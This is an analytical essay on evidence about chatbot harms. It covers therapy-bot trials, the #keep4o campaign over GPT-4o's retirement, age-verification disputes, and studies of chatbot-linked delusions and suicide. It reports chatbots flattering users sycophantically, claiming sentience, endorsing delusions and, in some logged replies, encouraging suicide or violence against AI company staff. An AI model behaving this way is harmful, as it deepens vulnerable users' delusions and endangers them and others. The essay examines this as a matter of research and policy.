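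Randomized trials give some support to the claim that chatbots help people, although the best-known ones did not test ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a trial, published in 2017, in which the chatbot Woebot significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. The trial lasted two weeks and compared Woebot with an e-book about depression among 70 participants. Woebot used replies its developers had written in advance, so it was very unlikely to tell users that they had awakened a sentient machine.

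A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College is closer to the present dispute because its chatbot, Therabot, generated its own text. Among 210 adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used Therabot had improved more after four weeks than those on a waiting list. But researchers had trained Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, and the trial did not test whether it worked better than other kinds of attention. These trials are good evidence that a chatbot built for therapy can relieve distress, but weaker evidence about a general-purpose product that nobody supervises. An average improvement can also hide severe harm to a few people.

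The evidence on companionship is more mixed. Studies mentioned in BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) suggest that people who talk to chatbots in moderation may feel less lonely, but that heavy use can isolate people.

Parents and survivors answer that a small share of ChatGPT's users is still a very large number of people, and that a benefit to most users does not excuse a defect. This answer is strong when the company could fix the defect and keep the benefit, but weaker when the same feature produces both, as many users of GPT-4o believe its warmth does.

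Survivors also question whether they chose the risk. Allan Brooks had asked for help explaining pi to his son, which most people would not consider dangerous. Etienne Brisson told O'Farrell, in *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, that people should think of harm from chatbots as they think of lung cancer from cigarettes, and assume it could happen to them. Taken literally, his comparison supports warnings more than prohibition, since adults may still buy cigarettes. An adult who had read a clear warning would be closer to making the free choice that Altman describes.

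Another objection is that the companies have a commercial interest in targeted safeguards. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their main products would be exempt. It featured Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The companies' interest doesn't make the argument for targeted safeguards wrong, but it gives parents good reason to ask who decides which products the safeguards cover.

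### Age checks, scanned chats and forbidden subjects

The GUARD Act, Senator Hawley's bill to restrict chatbots for minors, has also drawn opposition from groups that don't sell chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that companies can't keep minors out without also checking the ages of adults. The original bill would have required companies to collect identifying information, such as a government ID, a credit record or biometric data, from every user instead of relying on a box marked "I'm over 18". Companies would also have had to repeat the check periodically, which would have meant either storing the information or collecting it again.

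EFF points out that hackers have repeatedly breached companies that check ages. A breach could be especially damaging for chatbot users because an age check can tie their legal names to whatever they tell the chatbot. Some people would avoid chatbots because of that risk, including survivors of abuse, undocumented immigrants, transgender people and political dissidents. EFF also expects the rules to favor the largest AI companies, which can best afford to comply.

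Many early objections concerned the bill's reach. The day before the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote, Fight for the Future (2026), another digital-rights group, warned that it would force ID checks on users of every social media platform and any company website with a customer-service chatbot. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objected on libertarian grounds to criminal liability under a vague standard and to a ban that overrode parents' decisions. In late April 2026, EFF was still warning that the bill could put age checks on search engines.

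Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to "AI companions", which they defined as systems that have emotional exchanges with users or present a lasting character. This probably explains why some accounts describe a limit on companions and others a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. EFF acknowledged the improvement but still opposed the bill. Companies could now use financial records or an age-verified app-store account, but both are still tied to a real identity. The maximum fine had also risen from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, so a small developer unsure whether its product counted as a companion might block all minors. EFF gave the examples of an isolated teenager practicing conversation and a deployed soldier who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

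Requiring companies to step in when a user is in danger raises a separate privacy problem, because some program or employee has to read the conversations. Altman argued that chats with an AI deserve legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also wrote that automated systems would look for serious misuse, and that threats to someone's life might go to a human reviewer. These positions can be compatible, since doctors sometimes break confidentiality to save a life. But a doctor can examine the patient and ask more questions, while an automated filter may have only a few ambiguous lines to assess.

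People who know about the monitoring may also say less. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had hidden from her therapist and parents. An alert might have brought her help, or she might have kept quiet if she had known one was possible. Calling a teenager's parents could also be dangerous if they are violent or would throw the teenager out for being gay. If rules bar chatbots from discussing certain subjects, EFF expects companies facing heavy fines to censor whole topics, and it argues that teenagers need somewhere to ask questions without shame.

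Garcia and Torney have answered part of this. She thinks the product should never have got into such conversations, and he considers the companies' version of the argument cynical. Supporters of age limits can also point out that people already show ID to buy alcohol. OpenAI plans to estimate users' ages and in some cases ask for ID, which Altman called a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff", so defeating the bill would not preserve anonymity on ChatGPT. EFF still has a good reply about alcohol, because a shop clerk who checks a driver's license doesn't normally keep a copy with a record of the customer's secrets.

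The parents' best answer is that most of their demands don't require users to show ID. A company can test a model before release, publish its research and face lawsuits without knowing how old its users are. A less sycophantic model would protect all its users, including adults such as Brooks and Micky Small. EFF accepts that the concerns behind the bill are real, and wants targeted enforcement against bad actors and stronger privacy law. Its objections are strongest against age limits, monitoring and forbidden topics, and the parents could drop all three and still keep most of their demands.

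### How users won GPT-4o back, then lost it

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company had designed the new model to be less sycophantic (Lin 2025, *Your 5 is Not My 4o*). Within hours, thousands of people had posted petitions, testimonials and protests, many on X under the hashtag #keep4o. A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend" (Lai 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). In a post with 10,000 upvotes, a Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life" (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

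Altman agreed within days to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

Users did not fully get GPT-4o back. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The company regarded this as a safeguard, but for users who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations, it meant losing the model when they most wanted it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in November an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that he hoped the model "dies soon".

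On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that newer models had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention the lawsuits over the model.

Users organized again, this time with two weeks' notice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that members of a Reddit forum were planning protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. It is unclear how many people, if any, turned up. A petition passed 20,000 signatures. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded continued access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, which would let other people run it. The movement said its members would cancel their subscriptions together on February 13 if OpenAI refused. It also accused Altman of breaking a promise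 to give plenty of notice, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

The movement also disputed the 0.1% figure. OpenAI had counted hundreds of millions of free users who could not select GPT-4o, so the figure understated the model's popularity among people who had a choice. BBC News converted the percentage into 100,000 people by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. But 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025 would be about 800,000 people, far more than have joined any survivors' group.

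OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. On March 11, it also retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models that it said feedback from GPT-4o users had shaped (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and some users built their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

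### What users said they had lost

To study the first protest, Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025, and two researchers coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. One user wrote of losing a creative partner in a business, and another wrote that without GPT-4o, a companion called Rui was no longer Rui.

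Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned these grievances into a protest about rights. Using lists of words and phrases, she scored how strongly each post described a loss of choice and checked whether it also mentioned rights, consent or fair treatment. Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share rose to 51.6% among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief did not show a similar pattern.

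The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts, written by at most 16 people. In the 41 posts that described a loss of choice explicitly but less harshly, the share was 14.6%, no higher than in the rest of the sample. People who write that a company forced a change on them are also likely to mention rights, whatever first made them angry. Lai presents the results as associations, but she also calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst", which nine days of posts can't establish. The movement's press release went further, claiming that users deprived of choice were twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai had no data on who joined, because everyone in her sample was already posting under the hashtag.

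Wu's study is much larger and covers both protests. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, which 6,270 accounts published from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories. About 40% of the posts with enough content to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Wu counted up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
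|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

In 46% of posts with a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. They wanted access to the model in 42% and more control over which model they used in 20%. In 13%, they objected to the stigma of being called addicted or delusional.

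Wu's percentages are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Only one person has checked the software's coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and the coding of demands has not had the same check. The study may also have ties to the campaign to restore the model. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, published on a website that calls for the model's return, presents a similar analysis with eight themes and several of the same categories. Still, both studies suggest choice mattered to a substantial minority, while the relationship with the model or the quality of its companionship came up more often.

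Keeman and Keeman tested whether newer models had lost empathy, as many users complained. They ran 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times each, with GPT-4o and two newer models. An automated system gave each of 2,100 replies scores out of 10. Average empathy scores were almost the same, ranging from 8.73 for GPT-4o to 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Scores for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20. However, the newer models were more willing to give advice that should come from a professional, and their scores for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

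The largest gap appeared when a child disclosed self-harm. Early in that conversation, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. This supports the parents' complaint about GPT-4o more than it refutes the users' complaint. The researchers used their own company's scoring product and tested two small models, not the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Their scripts also lasted only ten turns, and a model can score well for empathy in such a test yet still feel unfamiliar to users mourning a companion that remembered months of conversation.

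### The same warmth in two lives

Rae (a pseudonym), a Michigan jewelry-maker, turned to ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare after a difficult divorce. Over many weeks, she and a GPT-4o companion called Barry began calling each other soulmates who had been together in many lifetimes. ChatGPT had told Micky Small much the same story about past lives and a soulmate. Rae says Barry encouraged her to go to a music festival alone and to contact her mother and sister after years of silence.

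Small expected a person to walk through a door, and when nobody came, she eventually stopped believing the story. Rae, by contrast, wanted support, and she got it every time she opened the app. When O'Farrell asked whether it bothered her that Barry never challenged her, she replied that her children, her customers and her finances already challenged her enough. This is a clear reason for wanting a chatbot that doesn't challenge her, though a critic would call its behavior sycophantic.

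Rae's account also includes an exchange that would worry a survivor. When she asked Barry to help with a dating profile, he changed the subject, then told her that she shouldn't date yet and that she was already loved. She took this as a sign that the relationship was getting serious. A chatbot had advised Brisson's uncle to cut off a doubting relative, so Brisson might see the start of isolation here. But Rae did reconnect with her family, so this one exchange doesn't prove that Barry harmed her.

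Other users relied on the model for practical help. BBC News' reporter heard from 41 people who were mourning GPT-4o, and 12 said it had helped with autism, ADHD or learning disabilities in ways other chatbots could not. A woman with severe dyslexia used it to read labels in shops, and another who can't recognize faces used it to follow films. Newer models can presumably read labels too, but one user, Ursie Hart, said they lacked GPT-4o's ability to distinguish a joke from a call for help. The Keeman results suggest the opposite about calls for help, at least in scripted conversations.

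Although their demands conflict, the movement and the survivors both say OpenAI built GPT-4o to attract emotional attachment and then blamed users for becoming attached. The movement points to Altman's one-word post, "her", when the model launched in 2024, an allusion to a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. The two groups disagree about whether the attachment was harmful. The Raines say it helped to kill their son, and Matthew Raine asked the Senate for the model's immediate withdrawal. #keep4o users say the withdrawal is what harmed them.

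The movement proposed a "safety waiver" that would let users keep GPT-4o without being switched to other models. It would suit Rae, who is an adult and knows what she wants. But Brooks was an adult too, and he would probably have signed one midway through his three-week delusion. A waiver protects the freedom of people who understand the risk, but someone in an AI delusion can lose that understanding and still be certain they have it.

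Brisson was more cautious than Raine. He hoped the retirement of GPT-4o would reduce some of the harm he was seeing, but he told O'Farrell that removing the model was not a good idea until users had proper support and real people to talk to. He compared the sudden end to withdrawal from an addiction and said the grief it caused was no better than the state people had been in before. Many of these users contacted the Human Line Project afterward. Brisson objected to how OpenAI removed the model, and the company could have addressed this by giving longer notice and helping those who needed it.

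### Who speaks for users?

Neither the Human Line Project nor the #keep4o campaign is a representative sample of GPT-4o users. The Human Line Project screens out applicants who are still sure of their delusions, so it hears mostly from people who now reject what the chatbot told them. The #keep4o posts come from people who were still attached to the model, and the average account in Wu's sample posted almost ten times. Users who had switched to GPT-5.2 without complaint, or stopped using chatbots after a bad experience, had little reason to use the hashtag.

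The movement's own survey has the same weakness. Only 1% of its 604 respondents reported that their social lives had got worse, and 47% of those who used the model as a disability aid said their therapists approved. These answers show that many committed users felt better, but people harmed by GPT-4o were unlikely to fill in a campaign's questionnaire. The survey also could not identify anyone who was being harmed without realizing it. Survivors know this happens because many of them were once sure the chatbot was good for them.

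That argument becomes dangerous if it treats happy users' testimony only as a symptom, because it then dismisses evidence from anyone who likes a chatbot. The movement's members are right to resent being called psychotic by people who have never met them. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who studies AI delusions, told the BBC that grieving for a chatbot was normal and might feel like losing a pet or a friend. It would be reasonable to believe Rae and Brooks about their own lives without assuming that either's experience is typical.

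Lawmakers have so far heard much more from the bereaved parents than from people like Rae. OpenAI has heard from both and can cite whichever group suits its plans. It pointed to users' feedback when it restored GPT-4o and to low use when it retired the model. The 0.1% figure measures how many people still chose GPT-4o, not whether it had done them good. To find out, the company could ask a random sample of former users, including those who never posted or sued, how they fared with and without it.

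## Do chatbots cause the harms the groups describe?

Survivors and families make three claims about cause, which are often conflated: that chatbots are present when people become delusional or suicidal, that chatbots make an existing illness worse, and, most strongly, that a chatbot can start an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Even with a good survey of former GPT-4o users, OpenAI could not determine whether the model had made anyone ill, because some people who fell ill while using it would have fallen ill anyway.

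Chatbot use clearly accompanies some delusions and suicides. There is a fairly good case that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, although nobody appears to have run the study that would prove it. There is little evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill, and much of the Human Line Project's argument for protecting everyone depends on that claim.

A chat log or a doctor's note can show that a patient used a chatbot. To show that the chatbot made an illness worse, researchers have to compare patients who used one with similar patients who did not, or compare the same patients with and without it. To show that chatbots start illness, researchers also need to know the base rate, which is the number of healthy people who would have fallen ill over the same period without using one.

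### Inside 19 people's conversations

The most detailed evidence about the conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), in which a Stanford team studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some had answered a survey that the team publicized online and by word of mouth between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. All 19 users had delusional conversations because the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

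The researchers wrote 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They couldn't check every message by hand, so they had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes, and compared its work with their own on 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.613 among the human coders. Gemini agreed with the people almost as much as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, kappa between Gemini and the humans was only 0.08, so the results for that code are close to useless.

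More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the team's definition (the paper's introduction puts it above 80%). The definition is broad, since it includes summarizing what the user has just said, as a good therapist does. The 37.5% of messages that ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are more worrying. Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and all but one of the users received such messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long.

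Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones, and rejected more than a third of the violent flags as mistakes. They then categorized the chatbots' responses, with some overlap because a chatbot could respond in more than one way.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
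|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper reports in one passage that the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but this is probably a mistake, because 17% is also the share in which it discouraged violence. A few users could also have written most of these messages, so the percentages don't measure the risk to a typical user. But some of the replies are alarming even if they are rare. One man believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he revive her first and then take revenge with her beside him. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

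The study has no comparison group. If 70% of the replies to 19 equally heavy users who stayed well had also been sycophantic, sycophancy alone could not explain who became delusional. A share of 30% would make sycophancy a much more plausible cause, though the users' delusions might still have come first and prompted the sycophantic replies. Romantic messages were also followed by longer conversations, but they may not have caused the extra length, because someone already absorbed in a chatbot is more likely both to declare love and to keep typing.

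Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations, and that the same behavior can occur in conversations without delusions. Jared Moore told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals. That cautious wording is justified because the logs contain replies that endorse delusions, which is encouragement whatever effect it has.

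The funding gives little reason to suspect bias in one direction. The team had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, a gift from OpenAI, and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models. Moore also held a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The link to the support group matters more, because the group's contacts helped determine whose logs the team saw. In the paper, the team thanks Etienne Brisson and Allan Brooks for connecting it with participants, and Brooks is suing OpenAI. He could not, however, have changed what ChatGPT wrote to other people.

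### What doctors wrote down

Medical records have the advantage that a clinician, not the user, judged how ill the person was. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, led a team that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. The records held more than 10 million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The words turned up in the notes of 126 patients, and two researchers judged whether each of those notes described possible harm. Aarhus University's *New research* reported that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients.

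Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Østergaard called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible because nobody had routinely asked patients about chatbots. Mentions of harm rose over time, but he attributed part of this to greater staff awareness. The university said the study did not document a direct causal relationship.

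In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, which came closer to separating worsened illness from new illness. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 73 patients with a diagnosis of psychosis whose notes discussed AI. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

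Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had reportedly worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions when a psychosis is new, and so hear more about chatbots.

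A patient having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 of outpatient treatment. Using categories proposed by John Torous and his co-authors, the researchers classed 18 patients as cases in which the chatbot amplified existing symptoms, and only three as cases in which it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. Three cases are too few to support any conclusion about healthy people in general, and the researchers' method of sorting cases has not been clinically validated. A hospital study is also likely to miss people like Brooks, who came out of his delusion without being admitted.

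The timing in the Vanderbilt records fits what survivors say about GPT-4o. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, which covers a little over half of the study period. But the number of people using ChatGPT also grew enormously in those years, and doctors had begun to read about AI psychosis.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, published in September 2026, analyzed 185 reports from a survey of people who report harm. It describes a suspected new mental illness in 44.9% of the reports and a worsening of an old one in 11.4%. Suspected new illness was thus about four times as common as worsening, whereas at Vanderbilt amplified symptoms were six times as common as new ones. Part of this difference must come from whom the researchers studied, since almost everyone at Vanderbilt was already a psychiatric patient. The survey also depends on what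 people told the researchers about their own or somebody else's health. An earlier mental illness was mentioned in 32.4% of the reports, and some people in the other reports may have had one that nobody had diagnosed.

### Which came first?

Unlike a one-time survey, individual cases can show the order of events. The best-known published case of new psychosis is the 26-year-old woman in San Francisco who relapsed three months after her recovery. Doctors who suspect that a drug causes a side effect often check whether the symptom clears when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. Her relapse after heavy chatbot use seems to fit that pattern, but her medication had also changed, so her case can't isolate the chatbot's effect. Augustin and colleagues note that her doctors' list of risk factors also includes a family history of psychosis and treating the chatbot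 as a god.

In a Canadian case, the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his few hours of gaming and social media had given way to most evenings alone with an AI. Someone who first met him then might have thought the chatbot had caused his illness. The chatbot may still have made his treatment harder.

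In another case, of mania brought on by drugs, doctors concluded that the chatbot was not the main cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behavior, treatment and mental state. Most survivors believe chatbots played a larger part in their own cases, but a chatbot that talks a sick person out of treatment does harm even if it played no part in starting the illness.

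Surveys suggest that illness often leads to heavier use. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analyzed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. People who had used generative AI averaged 13.90 on a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis, and people who had never used it averaged 13.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the users, though, 22.0% of those at elevated risk of psychosis talked to chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest.

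If merely trying a chatbot often caused psychotic symptoms, users and non-users should have differed more. But only 106 people had never used one, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. It would also miss harm that happens only to a few very heavy users. Because each person answered only once, the survey can't show whether heavy use raises risk or higher risk leads to heavy use. People with early symptoms may turn to a chatbot for comfort, and that comfort may then strengthen their symptoms.

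*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed teenagers over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, which is some evidence that these problems can come first. It also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That share is surprisingly high and deserves a follow-up in which researchers read the messages, because teenagers may count quite different replies as encouragement. The survey also can't show how many teenagers harmed themselves because of a chatbot's reply.

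### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional, so some have experimented on software that plays the user. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of a small OpenAI model. One copy played a person worried about an incident at work, with varying levels of paranoia. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from curious to paranoid. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other, which is the feedback loop that survivors call a spiral. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a worried employee may be more suggestible than a real person. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, which gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

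*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to simulate conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this person could become confident of something false, including when the chatbot told no lies and only selected facts that supported the person's suspicion.

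Suppose, for example, that Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer is spying on her, which is odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot mentions a true fact that would be twice as likely if she were right, so her odds rise to 2 to 9. After three more facts like it, they are 16 to 9, or 64%. Each step is reasonable if she assumes that the chatbot picked the facts impartially, but that assumption is wrong, and she can't see how the facts were picked.

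The word "cause" in that title is fair for the simulation, because the researchers varied the sycophancy and the beliefs changed. The simulation also counters the idea that only irrational people could be at risk. But unlike the simulated users, real people sleep, talk to friends and get bored, and researchers can't use the model to estimate how many of them would spiral.

Several papers from 2026 propose how such a loop might work in real people. In June, Augustin and colleagues published their "amplification spiral", and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, proposed a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, add that a chatbot's apparent empathy leads people to treat it as a companion.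 That paper, which the press covered in October, links companionship and mental health use to "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm. It brings together earlier research without adding data, so it should not count as further evidence that chatbots cause those outcomes.

These explanations make it more believable that chatbots worsen delusions. So does Luke Nicholls's finding that some models consistently validated a simulated user's delusions while others did not. But a real mechanism can still affect very few people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concluded that the evidence could suggest mechanisms but could not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion applies the right standard for proof, though a doctor advising a delusional patient has good reason to act on weaker evidence.

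### Who are the 560,000?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, put that percentage beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, which gives 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the same user count, each group would be 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

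Some of the 560,000 may not have been ill. OpenAI warned that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.04% of users showed these signs and OpenAI's system caught them all, but it also wrongly flagged another 0.03%. It would report 0.07%, and 43% of its flags would be wrong. The system could also have missed many people who were ill but didn't write about it.

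The bigger problem is that the reports lack a base rate. By a common estimate, about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 800 million people, that would be 200,000 people a year even without chatbots. Many of them would now be using ChatGPT when they fell ill. Their families would find disturbing conversations on their phones, and some would understandably blame the chatbot.

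The same reasoning applies to suicide. At the worldwide rate of about nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly 1,400 people in a population of 800 million would die by suicide each week. Sam Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. That is close to the expected number, so his estimate provides almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

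Interpreting the 0.07% requires knowing what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs in a week. If that share were also 0.07%, ChatGPT's users would show no excess. If it were 0.05%, they would include 160,000 more people with these signs than expected, but some of that excess could be due to people with symptoms using chatbots more, as Buck and Maheux's survey suggests. The evidence that chatbots cause these signs would be stronger if the same people showed more of them after they began using a chatbot heavily, or if they showed more after a company released a more sycophantic model and fewer after it withdrew that model.

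Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of ChatGPT users (0.07%) and messages (0.01%). Bergson and colleagues were mistaken to write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, because the figures would measure different things even if they were equal. The Danish study's 38 patients are also about 0.07% of its total, but the match with OpenAI's figure for users is a coincidence.

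Data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, give a rough idea of how common these conversations are. In an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, cited by Augustin and colleagues, severe distortion of reality occurred in fewer than one in a thousand, though it was more common when people discussed relationships and personal matters. This analysis also measured only what appeared in the conversations, not what happened to people afterward.

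### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics argue that people have always worked new technology into their delusions, and there is a long record of this. A paper from 1919 described patients with schizophrenia who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires, and later patients blamed radio, television and satellites. People who have frightening experiences they can't explain often blame the technology of their time. The Vanderbilt records support this view, because they contain as many patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use as patients whose psychosis a chatbot had reportedly worsened.

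People with delusions have also believed that the radio was sending them secret messages. The usual reply to this comparison is that a radio never answered. That is a good reason to expect chatbots to make delusions worse, since ChatGPT can supply new secret messages on request. It is less clear that chatbots make delusions more common, since a person who was going to become delusional anyway could have fixated on the radio instead.

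Augustin and colleagues suggest that previously healthy people may have more in common with those who drift into conspiracy theories or cults than with people who have schizophrenia. People can join a cult without having a psychotic illness, so if the researchers are right, hospital statistics on psychosis could stay flat while many people lost months to false beliefs. Brooks's case seems to fit this description better than schizophrenia.

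The sceptics' strongest argument is selection effects, the distortions that arise when the cases studied are not typical of the whole population. Moore's team studied people who said they had been harmed, and the Danish and American teams studied psychiatric patients. Lawyers choose severe cases with good records, and journalists choose dramatic ones. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a study by Chung and colleagues (2026) of 71 news articles that covered only 36 cases. The researchers found that coverage concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Of the 60 articles for which they had the information, 51 included calls for regulation.

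The press also sometimes makes the research sound firmer than it is. Harrison Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026) covered the hypothesis published by Augustin and colleagues. In October, the headline of her article *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026) described chatbots as apparently "causing" harm, although the paper it covered, by Maurich Novelli and colleagues, only reviewed earlier studies. Such headlines can affect later evidence, because readers may reinterpret their own breakdowns and doctors may start writing "ChatGPT" in their notes.

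Survivors have a good answer to part of this objection. News coverage can't have changed a chat log that predates it, and the logs contain replies that no responsible person would send to someone in crisis. Selection also can't explain why some models respond much worse than others to the same delusional messages. These replies support the claim that chatbots can worsen delusions, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens or whether the user would have stayed well without the chatbot.

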